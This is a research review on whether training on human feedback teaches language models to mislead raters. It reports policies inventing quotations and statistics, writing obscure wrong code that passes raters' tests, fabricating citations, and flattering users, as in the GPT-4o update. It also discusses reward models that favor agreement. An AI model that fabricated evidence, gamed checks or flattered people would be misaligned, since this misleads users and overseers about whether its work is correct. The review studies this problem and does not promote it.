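Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In question answering, they more often said they were certain that a wrong answer was right. In programming, the increase was mainly in mistaken verdicts given with 75 percent confidence, perhaps because raters knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a solution to a hard problem. The programming bonus was $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence but only $2 for "unsure", which encouraged people to take a side, so the confidence percentages are not true probabilities.

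*RLHS* (2025) later found a similar weakness in satisfaction ratings. People used a Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback, decided whether to buy a product and rated their satisfaction. Their ratings were slightly higher than those of a second group, whose model was trained on feedback that took account of simulated later outcomes, but fell sharply once they learned more about how their decisions had turned out. The experiment has no base policy for comparison and measures satisfaction instead of correctness, so it can't confirm the rise in false positives. It does show that feedback given too early can favor a model that people later rate lower.

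### How the wrong answers changed

Both the base and the trained question-answering policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more convincing. In one example, both gave the same wrong answer to a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The base policy offered general reasoning about publishing costs, while the trained policy supplied what looked like long quotations from the passage, with named researchers and figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater accepted the trained policy's answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

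The trained policy also quoted real fragments of passages selectively, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up. The base policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed, while the trained policy more often defended its wrong answer throughout. The trained policy's logical errors tended to appear within a plausible chain of causes and were harder to see than the base policy's.

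In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the base policy's typically failed the first. Those from the trained policy were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide code into small named parts, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. In one pair of programs, the base policy's error was easy to find because it was in a short function called "check". The trained policy's program used tangled loops and conditions instead. The rater couldn't follow it and turned to tests, all of which it passed. It passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the program the rater had rejected passed 58.3 percent.

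Raters often look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these. This was an improvement, but it also removed a clue that raters had used to identify programs with deeper faults.

### From these results to exploitation

The argument for exploitation starts from the fact that the training reward resembled the raters. Training raised the reward, and some of the increase came from wrong outputs that should have earned none. Different people then accepted more wrong outputs, though they tried as hard as before and did not know which policy they were judging. The features that people use to check outputs, such as quotations, consistency and performance on simple tests, had also changed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit human weaknesses.

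Another experiment supports the idea that what fools an automatic checker can also fool people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for wrong solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model would accept, and retrained the smaller model between rounds to catch them. Over successive rounds the flaws became subtler, and people working under a time limit became worse at spotting them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the human results come from a pilot with design flaws. They also asked for deception outright, so the experiment shows that the skill can transfer to human judges but not that ordinary training produces it.

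The largest gap in Wen and colleagues' evidence is that raters judged the policy only before and after training. A policy that learned early to insert quotations and then stopped changing would give the same results as one that grew steadily more misleading. Raters would have to judge checkpoints in between to show whether false positives keep rising with optimization pressure, and whether they start to rise before or after correctness levels off.

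The programs that passed raters' own tests are limited evidence that training taught the policy to mislead raters. The policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and the raters also wrote simple tests, so a program that handles easy inputs will pass both kinds even if the policy has learned nothing about how people check code. Wen and colleagues suggest only that models "may learn to predict and hack" these tests. Some of the change may also be progress that doesn't count under an all-or-nothing standard of correctness. In four published pairs of wrong programs, the trained policy's program passed more of the official tests than the base policy's in two pairs and fewer in the other two.

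Less readable code could also be a by-product of a reward that gives no credit for clarity. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add that the training code limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense ones. Kirchner and colleagues observed a similar loss of readability when the reward involved no human judgment. They trained a model solely to get the right answers to grade-school math problems, then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training. The solutions had grown longer and often worked through a problem in several ways, and late in training many were nearly unintelligible.

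This explains how code can become confusing without anyone to exploit, but not why raters would approve confusing code. Someone who can't follow a solution might just as well reject it, and Kirchner and colleagues measured accuracy, not approval. In the programming experiment, the simple tests gave raters a reason to accept code they couldn't read. Two side effects of the same reward could therefore combine to mislead people, even if the policy hadn't learned to mislead them as a separate skill. The question-answering result is harder to explain as a by-product, because the policy's reward depended directly on how good its arguments looked to a model of human preferences, and its arguments for wrong answers became more persuasive.

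Fabricated evidence has also been found in a much broader set of models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some versions were from before the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and some were from after it. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent before that training and 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the trained versions but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations, not on whether they existed, favored the trained versions' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more.

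This is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A model that has learned to follow instructions might also produce citations on request, whether or not it can recall real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changes too.

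Wen and colleagues changed the reward to true correctness, trained policies for both tasks on it, and had raters judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards, which suggests that flaws in those rewards caused most of the original increase.

Flawed rewards can produce misleading outputs whether or not the policy internally distinguishes its misleading answers from its honest ones. Wen and colleagues tested for such a distinction with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar probe to identify faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a hidden trigger appeared. That probe scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On Wen and colleagues' trained policy, even an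 improved version did little better than guessing. The policy may have had no internal marker of deception, in which case "learning to mislead" describes only how its outputs affect people. Alternatively, the probe may have been measuring the wrong signal. Naboulsi planned a similar test for fabricated citations and decided in advance to treat a failure as evidence only that the probe had not transferred to a new task.

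## The case that optimization amplifies biases raters share

The third explanation, amplified rater bias, requires only that raters err in the same direction. It can occur without random noise or a policy that learns to mislead.

Random errors tend to cancel out as more raters are added, but shared ones do not. Suppose 60 percent of people would choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one. Collecting a thousand labels only gives a more precise estimate of that share, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will score the flattering answer higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters working under stress. They point out that the bias doesn't require raters to influence one another, because independent judgments that lean the same way still produce a biased average. They propose a test of whether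 stress shifts ratings but have no data yet.

### Evidence of a shared preference for agreement

Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or go along with their views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

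In an experiment from "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", crowdworkers compared pairs of answers to a user who had stated a misconception. One answer argued convincingly that the user was right, and the other explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. They weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They also couldn't check the facts online.

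People tend to prefer advice that endorses their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants in total. Participants read advice about a hypothetical conflict in one experiment and discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot in the other. In both, they rated responses that endorsed the user's behavior about 9 percent higher in quality than responses that did not. Such advice has no answer key, so the result shows a shared preference but not a rise in factual errors.

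The most recent test suggests that the bias is weaker than these experiments might imply, and that it depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) graded how far answers in three sets of human preference data agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more exceeded the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

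Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a reward model could learn to favor agreement even if raters made no mistakes. If most claims in the data are true, raters are right to prefer answers that agree with those claims, but the reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. The policy would then earn reward for agreeing with false claims too.

### The covariance identity

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the clearest account of this amplification. In its analysis, optimization makes a behavior more common if that behavior is overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward answers.

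They assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base policy. For a given prompt, the trained policy then produces each answer y with probability

π_trained(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the optimization pressure. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

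Let g(y) measure any behavior, for example by equaling 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g after training is E_base[g × e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting its average before training gives

E_trained[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

because the covariance is E_base[g × e^(βr)] − E_base[g] × Z. Everything on the right-hand side concerns the base policy's answers and their rewards, so in principle a developer could calculate the change before training.

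If g is always 0 or 1, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base policy's answers that show the behavior, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. Suppose 20 percent of the base policy's answers endorse the false belief, and that these earn a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0. With β = 1, the share rises to 40 percent, and with β = 2 to 65 percent. If the base policy endorses the belief only 1 percent of the time, β = 1 raises this to less than 3 percent. A policy that almost never makes a mistake gives weak optimization little to amplify.

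Best-of-n has its own version:

E_best-of-n[g] − E_base[g] = n × Cov_base(g, U^(n−1))

U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is selected if it beats the other n − 1 draws, which has probability U^(n−1), and any of the n draws can be the winner. If the 20 percent of answers that endorse the false belief all outscore the corrections, best-of-4 selects one of them 59 percent of the time. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the answers rank, whereas the training formula also depends on the size of the rewards.

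### From agreement to approved errors

Shapira and colleagues apply their identity to agreement with false beliefs and do not discuss the approval–correctness gap. But the identity holds for any bounded measure of behavior, so g can also be 1 for an answer that is wrong and approved, and 0 for every other answer. Its average is (1 − correctness) × FPR, the part of the gap that comes from wrong answers. Applying the identity to right answers that raters reject and subtracting the result gives the change in the whole gap:

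change in gap = Cov_base(a − c, e^(βr)) / Z

where a is 1 if raters approve the answer and c is 1 if it is correct. The gap widens when the reward weight has a higher covariance with approval than with correctness. For raters who disagree with one another, a can be the probability that a new rater approves.

The table applies this to a base policy that is right half the time, judged by raters with an FPR of 40 percent and an FNR of 20 percent. In the second row, answers that raters approve earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In the third row, confident answers earn 1 and hesitant ones earn 0. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are confident. Among wrong answers, raters approve 60 percent of the confident ones and 20 percent of the hesitant ones. Among right answers, they approve 90 percent of the confident ones and 70 percent of the hesitant ones. Optimization pressure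 is β = 1 in both rows.

| Case | Approval | Correctness | FPR | FNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10 points |
| Reward follows approval | 80% | 58% | 64% | 8% | 22 points |
| Reward follows confident tone | 67% | 50% | 49% | 15% | 17 points |

A reward that follows approval also raises correctness, because these raters do better than chance. A reward for confidence raises approval while correctness stays flat, which is the pattern in dispute. In that case, the policy has only learned to use a confident tone more often. Both calculations assume that new raters have the same biases as the original ones.

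### How rater bias becomes reward

When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in a yes-or-no behavior is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in parentheses the mean reward gap. To trace it back to the raters, they pair every answer that agrees with the false belief with every answer that corrects it, and take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log odds over all pairs. Differences between a reward model's scores estimate the same log odds, so the statistic equals the mean reward gap if the model fits the raters' preferences perfectly.

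A simple count of which answer wins more often can give the wrong sign. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer with a probability of 60 percent in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average, and weak optimization reduces it. The match between bias and reward can also break down if no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the bias statistic favors agreement and the best-fitting reward model favors correction. They prove that this cannot happen if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

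Strong optimization can reverse a shift toward agreement because the weights grow exponentially with reward. Suppose half the base policy's answers agree with the user and all of these earn a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 99 percent earn 0 and 1 percent earn 10, for an average of 0.1. Agreement has the higher average reward and rises to 53 percent at β = 0.2. At β = 1, the rare corrections that earn 10 dominate, and agreement falls to about 1 percent. The opposite can happen if a few answers that endorse the user's error earn extremely high rewards. A short training run may therefore give a misleading forecast of a long one.

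### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favor agreement with the user. They used questions compiled by Sharma and colleagues, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from a model instructed to correct errors. All three reward models gave the correcting answers higher average scores on most prompts, but favored the agreeing answers on roughly 30 to 40 percent.

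They next applied best-of-n to a different policy that had not been instructed to agree or correct. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the reward had favored agreement and less sycophantic where it had favored correction. The tilt measured on one model's instructed answers therefore also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. This is informative because the result would have been almost automatic if the tilt had been measured on the same answers that best-of-n chose from.

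A version of the second policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but this is only one pair of models. When most prompts lean toward correction, the direction of the tilt alone would not predict an overall rise in sycophancy. The change also depends on the size of each gap and how often the policy already agrees.

The experiment has other limits. Telling a model to support the user also makes its tone more encouraging, and the reward models may have favored that tone. Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. Some prompts contain no false belief to endorse, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. Companies often use much larger private reward models, which might have different biases. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, neither of which exists in practice.

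Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized answers against the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling made answers less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs or repeat a user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to what users wanted to hear. The covariance identity allows for both directions because each behavior has its own covariance with reward, so it explains little unless someone measures that covariance beforehand. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

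Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the effect through training, using a language model instead of people as the judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For each value, they trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a judge that emphasized the value and one with a judge that favored its opposite. The difference in how often the two copies agreed inappropriately grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

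This steady growth would be expected from amplification, but the effect is small, and values picked at random shifted behavior in both directions. The experiment shows that optimization can strengthen a bias in the judge's instructions, but it does not show that human raters have supplied such a bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known production case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

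OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) reported that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

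The same preference affected the tests before release. The small group of users who tried the new version in trials against the old one seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

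The covariance identity suggests how adding a signal could have had this effect. When optimization is weak, the change in agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and the total reward. If agreement has a negative covariance with the main signal and a positive one with the ratings, giving the ratings more weight can make its covariance with the total reward positive, even if neither signal changes.

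This account fits the shared-bias explanation well, since users who had not supplied the training signal also liked the result. But OpenAI called the account an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also did not report correctness, so we can't tell from this case how far approval and correctness diverged.

Other developers have seen related problems with user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's production chatbots, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. A reward model trained on these ratings learned to favor flattery, and the developers decided not to use it directly for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a policy trained to earn "Love" reactions received 28 percent more of them when that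 goal had a high weight, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This makes sense if users mostly react as a conversation closes, because goodbyes would then accompany satisfaction without causing it.

### Where shared bias fits among the Goodhart mechanisms

The goodbye example is a case of causal Goodhart, and most shared biases resemble it. A confident tone or agreement with the user can raise approval while correctness stays the same.

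The classification also depends on how developers optimize. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, if a measure has a second cause that nobody has accounted for, selecting for high scores makes that cause act as extra noise, which usually worsens regressional Goodhart. The effect becomes causal when someone acts on the second cause directly. By this standard, choosing the most flattering of n existing answers is regressional, while training a policy to flatter is causal, even though both rely on the same bias. The distinction is not sharp, as Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind.

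"Causal" is still the more useful label, because developers can identify a shared bias and correct for it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example, where β = 1 and agreement earned 1 point more than correction, the penalty is 1 point, and agreement stays at 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. Applying it would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy optimized against the detector might exploit the detector's errors.

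People who favor this explanation and people who believe that policies exploit their raters can accept all of these results. Both sides even use the word "exploit." Shapira and colleagues write that optimization pressure "exploits the reward gap," and Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI assistants exploit the weaknesses of human feedback. Those who emphasize shared bias hold that the weakness was already in the ratings and any optimizer would have amplified it, while those who emphasize exploitation focus on how training made the policy better at getting wrong answers past people. A rising false positive rate is consistent with both views. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* points out that an adversary can exploit any difference between measure and goal, so calling the effect "adversarial" doesn't settle the matter either.

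The simplest version of the shared-bias explanation does not fit Wen and colleagues' results well. If raters are too impressed by a confident or persuasive style, approval should rise for correct answers as well as wrong ones, as it does in the table above. The study's small samples showed little sign of this. That is unsurprising in programming, where correct programs already pass the simple tests that raters write, but in question answering a more persuasive style should have helped correct answers too.

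## Whether correctness had room to improve

The case against feedback-trained policies depends on correctness staying flat while approval rises. But flat correctness shows what training favored only if the policy could have learned to answer more accurately. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the policy had little room to learn this in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments.

They found the problem while preparing a follow-up study that used AI feedback instead of human feedback. When they reran the original code, their trained policies gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98 percent of questions. The base policy released with the study was similarly skewed, answering B 88.5 percent of the time. If A and B are correct equally often, a policy that gives the same letter on 98 percent of questions can be right on at most 52 percent of them, however good its arguments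 are.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

The training code gave the policy only about the first 482 of a story's roughly 5,000 tokens. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is 8.5 times the length the code kept.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed GPT-4o each story in full and in shortened form, and asked whether the shortened form still settled the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it picked the right answer from the full story for 95 percent of the training set and 92 percent of the validation set.

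These figures imply a rough ceiling. A policy that got every answerable validation question right and guessed on the others would score

13.6 + 86.4 / 2 = 56.8 percent

The base policy's correctness was already about 52 percent. Given the 9-point margin of error on a change in correctness, a policy that had learned everything available to it could still have shown no detectable improvement. The ceiling is approximate, because an opening passage can contain hints and some wrong options look wrong even without the story.

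The reward models had even less information. Both received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. They could score arguments higher for sounding good, but unlike the human raters, who had the passage, they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

This may also explain some of the fabricated evidence. A policy given a tenth of a story can't quote the rest. If its example answers contain quotations from parts it wasn't given, imitating them already teaches it to invent quotations. That would fit the finding that the base policy fabricated evidence too.

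Wen and colleagues said their result emerges from "standard, innocuous practices." Their appendix lists the inputs at each training stage but doesn't mention the passage. It omits the passage even for the policy, which did receive the opening of the story, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll regard the missing text as a pair of major bugs that any developer would try to remove.

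The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, the same limit it set for programs, which truncated 30 to 35 percent of them. The base policy still solved about 35 percent of the problems. In the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the effect in programming.

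### The rerun with full stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering, where the original policy had answered first and then argued for its answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and the new instructions but went back to giving the policy shorter stories and the reward model no story.

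| Run | Model | Story | Reasoning first | Accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | No | about 52% → about 50% |
| Rerun with all changes | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | Yes | 49% → 72% |
| Rerun with the cuts restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Yes | Little better than chance |

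The final accuracy of 72 percent is more informative than the size of the gain. The training curve for the full-story run starts at 36 percent and ends at 70. A start so far below chance suggests that responses without a readable answer counted as wrong. More responses ran out of space before reaching an answer early in training, so part of the improvement may come from the policy learning to finish its responses. But no policy could reach 72 percent by repeating one letter, and by the end of training the trained policy's answers were fairly evenly split between A and B.

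The two Llama 3.1 runs used the same model and instructions, but correctness was near chance without the full text of the story and above 70 percent with it. This is good evidence that the missing text kept correctness flat in the original study. It doesn't show whose access mattered, because the critics restored the full text to the policy and the reward model together. A policy that can read the story might improve even under a reward model that can't, if accurate answers happen to come with better arguments.

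In the original study and in the critics' reproduction of it, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. With Llama 3.1 and the new instructions, that pattern disappeared even when the critics restored the cuts, which left the policy and the reward model as badly informed as before. The cuts therefore can't be the only cause, which contradicts the critics' own summary attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Either the new model or the new instructions must have contributed to the change, but the critics did not test the two separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile in both cases, since it would depend on one aging model or on one way of wording the task.

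Their definition of reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, is also narrower than the question at issue. It excludes a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, even though that policy would still widen the gap between approval and correctness. The original fall in accuracy was only about 2 points, and its disappearance is little evidence about persuasion, which the rerun did not measure.

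### What the rerun leaves open

The critics acknowledge that they examined only one of the three settings, used no human raters and changed several things at once. They left out further comparisons because each full-story run took eight A100 processors about three days. They consider it clearly true in theory that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt whether the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators, and they suspect that the experiment's faults inflated its effect sizes.

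Without human raters, the rerun can't show whether wrong answers became more convincing. Nor would a narrower gap have settled the matter. Suppose raters had judged the full-story run and their error rates had moved as they did in the original study under the general reward. The false positive rate (FPR) rose there from 47 to 70 percent. If about half the answers were right, the reported error rates imply that the false negative rate (FNR) fell from roughly 35 to 26 percent. With correctness rising from 49 to 72 percent, the gap would have been

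before: 0.51 × 47 − 0.49 × 35 ≈ 7 points

after: 0.28 × 70 − 0.72 × 26 ≈ 1 point

The gap between approval and correctness would have almost closed, even though each wrong answer had become much harder to reject. Room for correctness to rise can hide how much a policy has learned to mislead evaluators, and a lack of room can exaggerate it. The missing experiment is a human study of the full-story policies that reports the false positive rate (FPR) on questions that both the earlier and the later policy got wrong.

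The critique also doesn't undermine the original human measurements. People with the passage in front of them accepted the same wrong claims more often after training. If anything, the comparison is cleaner because the policy nearly always answers B. It isn't picking the wrong answers that are easiest to defend, so only its arguments could have improved. But given the critique, flat correctness no longer shows that training could have made the policy either more correct or merely more convincing.

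### The original authors' reply

Wen's group answered in a section of the LessWrong version that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They called the experiment a "model organism," meaning a model in which researchers set up the conditions for a problem so that they can study it. They said they had not intended the model to deceive humans. They had used no prompt, example answer or reward term to elicit deception, and in their view the reward models differed enough from real raters that the effect on those raters counted as unintended. They called intentionality a spectrum and said reasonable people might draw the line elsewhere.

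They gave two reasons for considering the setup realistic. First, popular training libraries routinely truncate text, and many companies can't afford to train on long documents, though leading laboratories may be able to. Second, they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They cited earlier research on debate in which judges also worked without the source.

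Truncation is common, as the reply says, but here it removed the answer from nearly nine examples in ten. That changes what the policy can learn, whereas trimming an occasional long document only causes some loss of accuracy. The reply is also somewhat at odds with the paper's claim to have used innocuous practices.

Debate research provides a precedent for withholding the source text from the judge, but not for using a poorly informed policy. In the usual setup, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes it, two models read the text and argue for opposite answers, and a judge sees only the transcript. The judge can do without the text because both debaters know the story and can expose each other's mistakes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add that the debate study that Wen's group followed marked whether quotations really appeared in the story. In the disputed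 experiment, a single poorly informed policy argued for one answer, and the judge had no way to verify its claims.

The training labels also fit poorly with the idea that the reward model was imitating hurried people. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on human judgments from the same debate study, which had told its judges to do their best and set no time limit. The reward model's weakness came from the information it was given rather than from rushed judgments.

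### When only persuasion can improve

The dispute points to two conditions that must hold before correctness can rise. The policy must sometimes find the right answer, and the reward must favor right answers over wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived both from a model of GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the share of wrong answers to a prompt. If the reward simply accepts or rejects each answer, p changes at the rate

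dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is a learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and J = 1 − FPR − FNR, with both error rates now belonging to the reward instead of the raters. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. J is the difference between these, so it measures how far the reward favors being right.

Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. At zero, training has no systematic effect on correctness. The factor p²(1 − p)² is zero when the policy always gets a prompt wrong or always gets it right, because the method then has no mix of right and wrong answers to compare. To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and corrupted the verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero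 and fell when it was below.

A poor reward can also slow the improvement in correctness so much that it is easy to miss in a short training run. When half the answers are wrong, the formula gives J/σ = 2 for a perfect reward and about 0.2 for a reward with an FPR of 50 percent and an FNR of 40 percent. Correctness therefore starts to rise only a tenth as fast with the poorer reward.

The question-answering experiments came close to failing both conditions. The policy could rarely work out the answer, and a reward model without access to the story had little basis for favoring right answers. The reward still favored arguments that sounded better. This resembles the earlier example of a reward for confident tone, where J was zero and approval rose while correctness stayed flat. Such a run does not show a policy giving up correctness for persuasion, because the reward never favored correctness.

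In the programming experiment, by contrast, the reward never rejected a right program, because any program that passes the full test suite also passes its two simplest tests. J was therefore positive whenever some wrong programs failed the simple tests, yet correctness barely moved. The formula treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally likely to earn the reward, but some wrong programs pass the simple tests and others fail them. Suppose that on some problem 5 percent of the policy's programs are right, 50 percent are wrong but pass both simple tests, and 45 percent fail. If training removes the failures and keeps the other programs in proportion, 9 percent are right and 91 percent are wrong but pass. The reward rises by 45 points and correctness by 4. Training on the full suite could in principle raise correctness on the same problem to 100 percent.

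A weak test suite doesn't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on test suites that accept some wrong programs but still favor right ones on average. The share of wrong programs that passed drifted down in one of its three groups of runs and stayed flat in the other two. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where the researchers could have predicted the problem by inspecting the tests.

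### Checks before interpreting a gap

A researcher can test for both conditions before hiring raters. The table lists five checks and what is known about each for the original study.

| Check | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy's input contain what it needs? | Not in 86 to 88% of examples | Description cut in 30 to 35% of problems |
| Does a full answer fit within the output limit? | Unknown | Only if the program is under 384 tokens |
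| Is the base policy sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same prompt? | Doubtful, given its fixed letter | Unknown |
| Does the reward favor right answers over wrong ones? | Little basis for doing so | Yes, but not over wrong programs that pass two simple tests |
| Does correctness rise when the reward is true correctness? | Yes | Yes |

The third check needs repeated samples for every prompt, because average accuracy doesn't show whether training could improve correctness. An average of 35 percent could mean that the policy solves each problem about a third of the time, which gives training plenty of correct answers to reinforce, or that it always solves 35 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, which gives training no correct answers to reinforce on the problems it fails. With multiple-choice questions, researchers should also count how often the policy picks each letter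 and swap the order of the options, since a policy can get some questions right without reading them.

The fourth check needs a slightly different test when the reward model gives scores instead of verdicts. The researcher pairs a right answer with a wrong one for each question and counts how often the right one scores higher. A figure near 50 percent means that the scores don't favor correct answers, so training on them doesn't push the policy toward correctness. The paired answers should match in length and tone, or the right one may score higher only because it is better written. Repeating the test during training is also useful, because the policy may learn to write wrong answers that the reward model scores more highly.

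The last check works like a positive control. Wen and colleagues ran it and took the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. The rise also counts against the simplest version of the critique, that correctness could not have moved at all. For programming, it is fairly strong evidence that the flawed reward, not a lack of room, held correctness back. For question answering, a rise of a few points would fit within the ceiling of about 57 percent, and the result doesn't show that either disputed reward gave the policy any incentive to improve.

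### Work that raters cannot check

A defender of the original experiment can answer that its faults resemble the situation people worry about. As models take on harder work, raters will less often be able to tell whether it is right. The reward will then carry little information about correctness, as it did in the experiment, and developers will have no answer key to check against.

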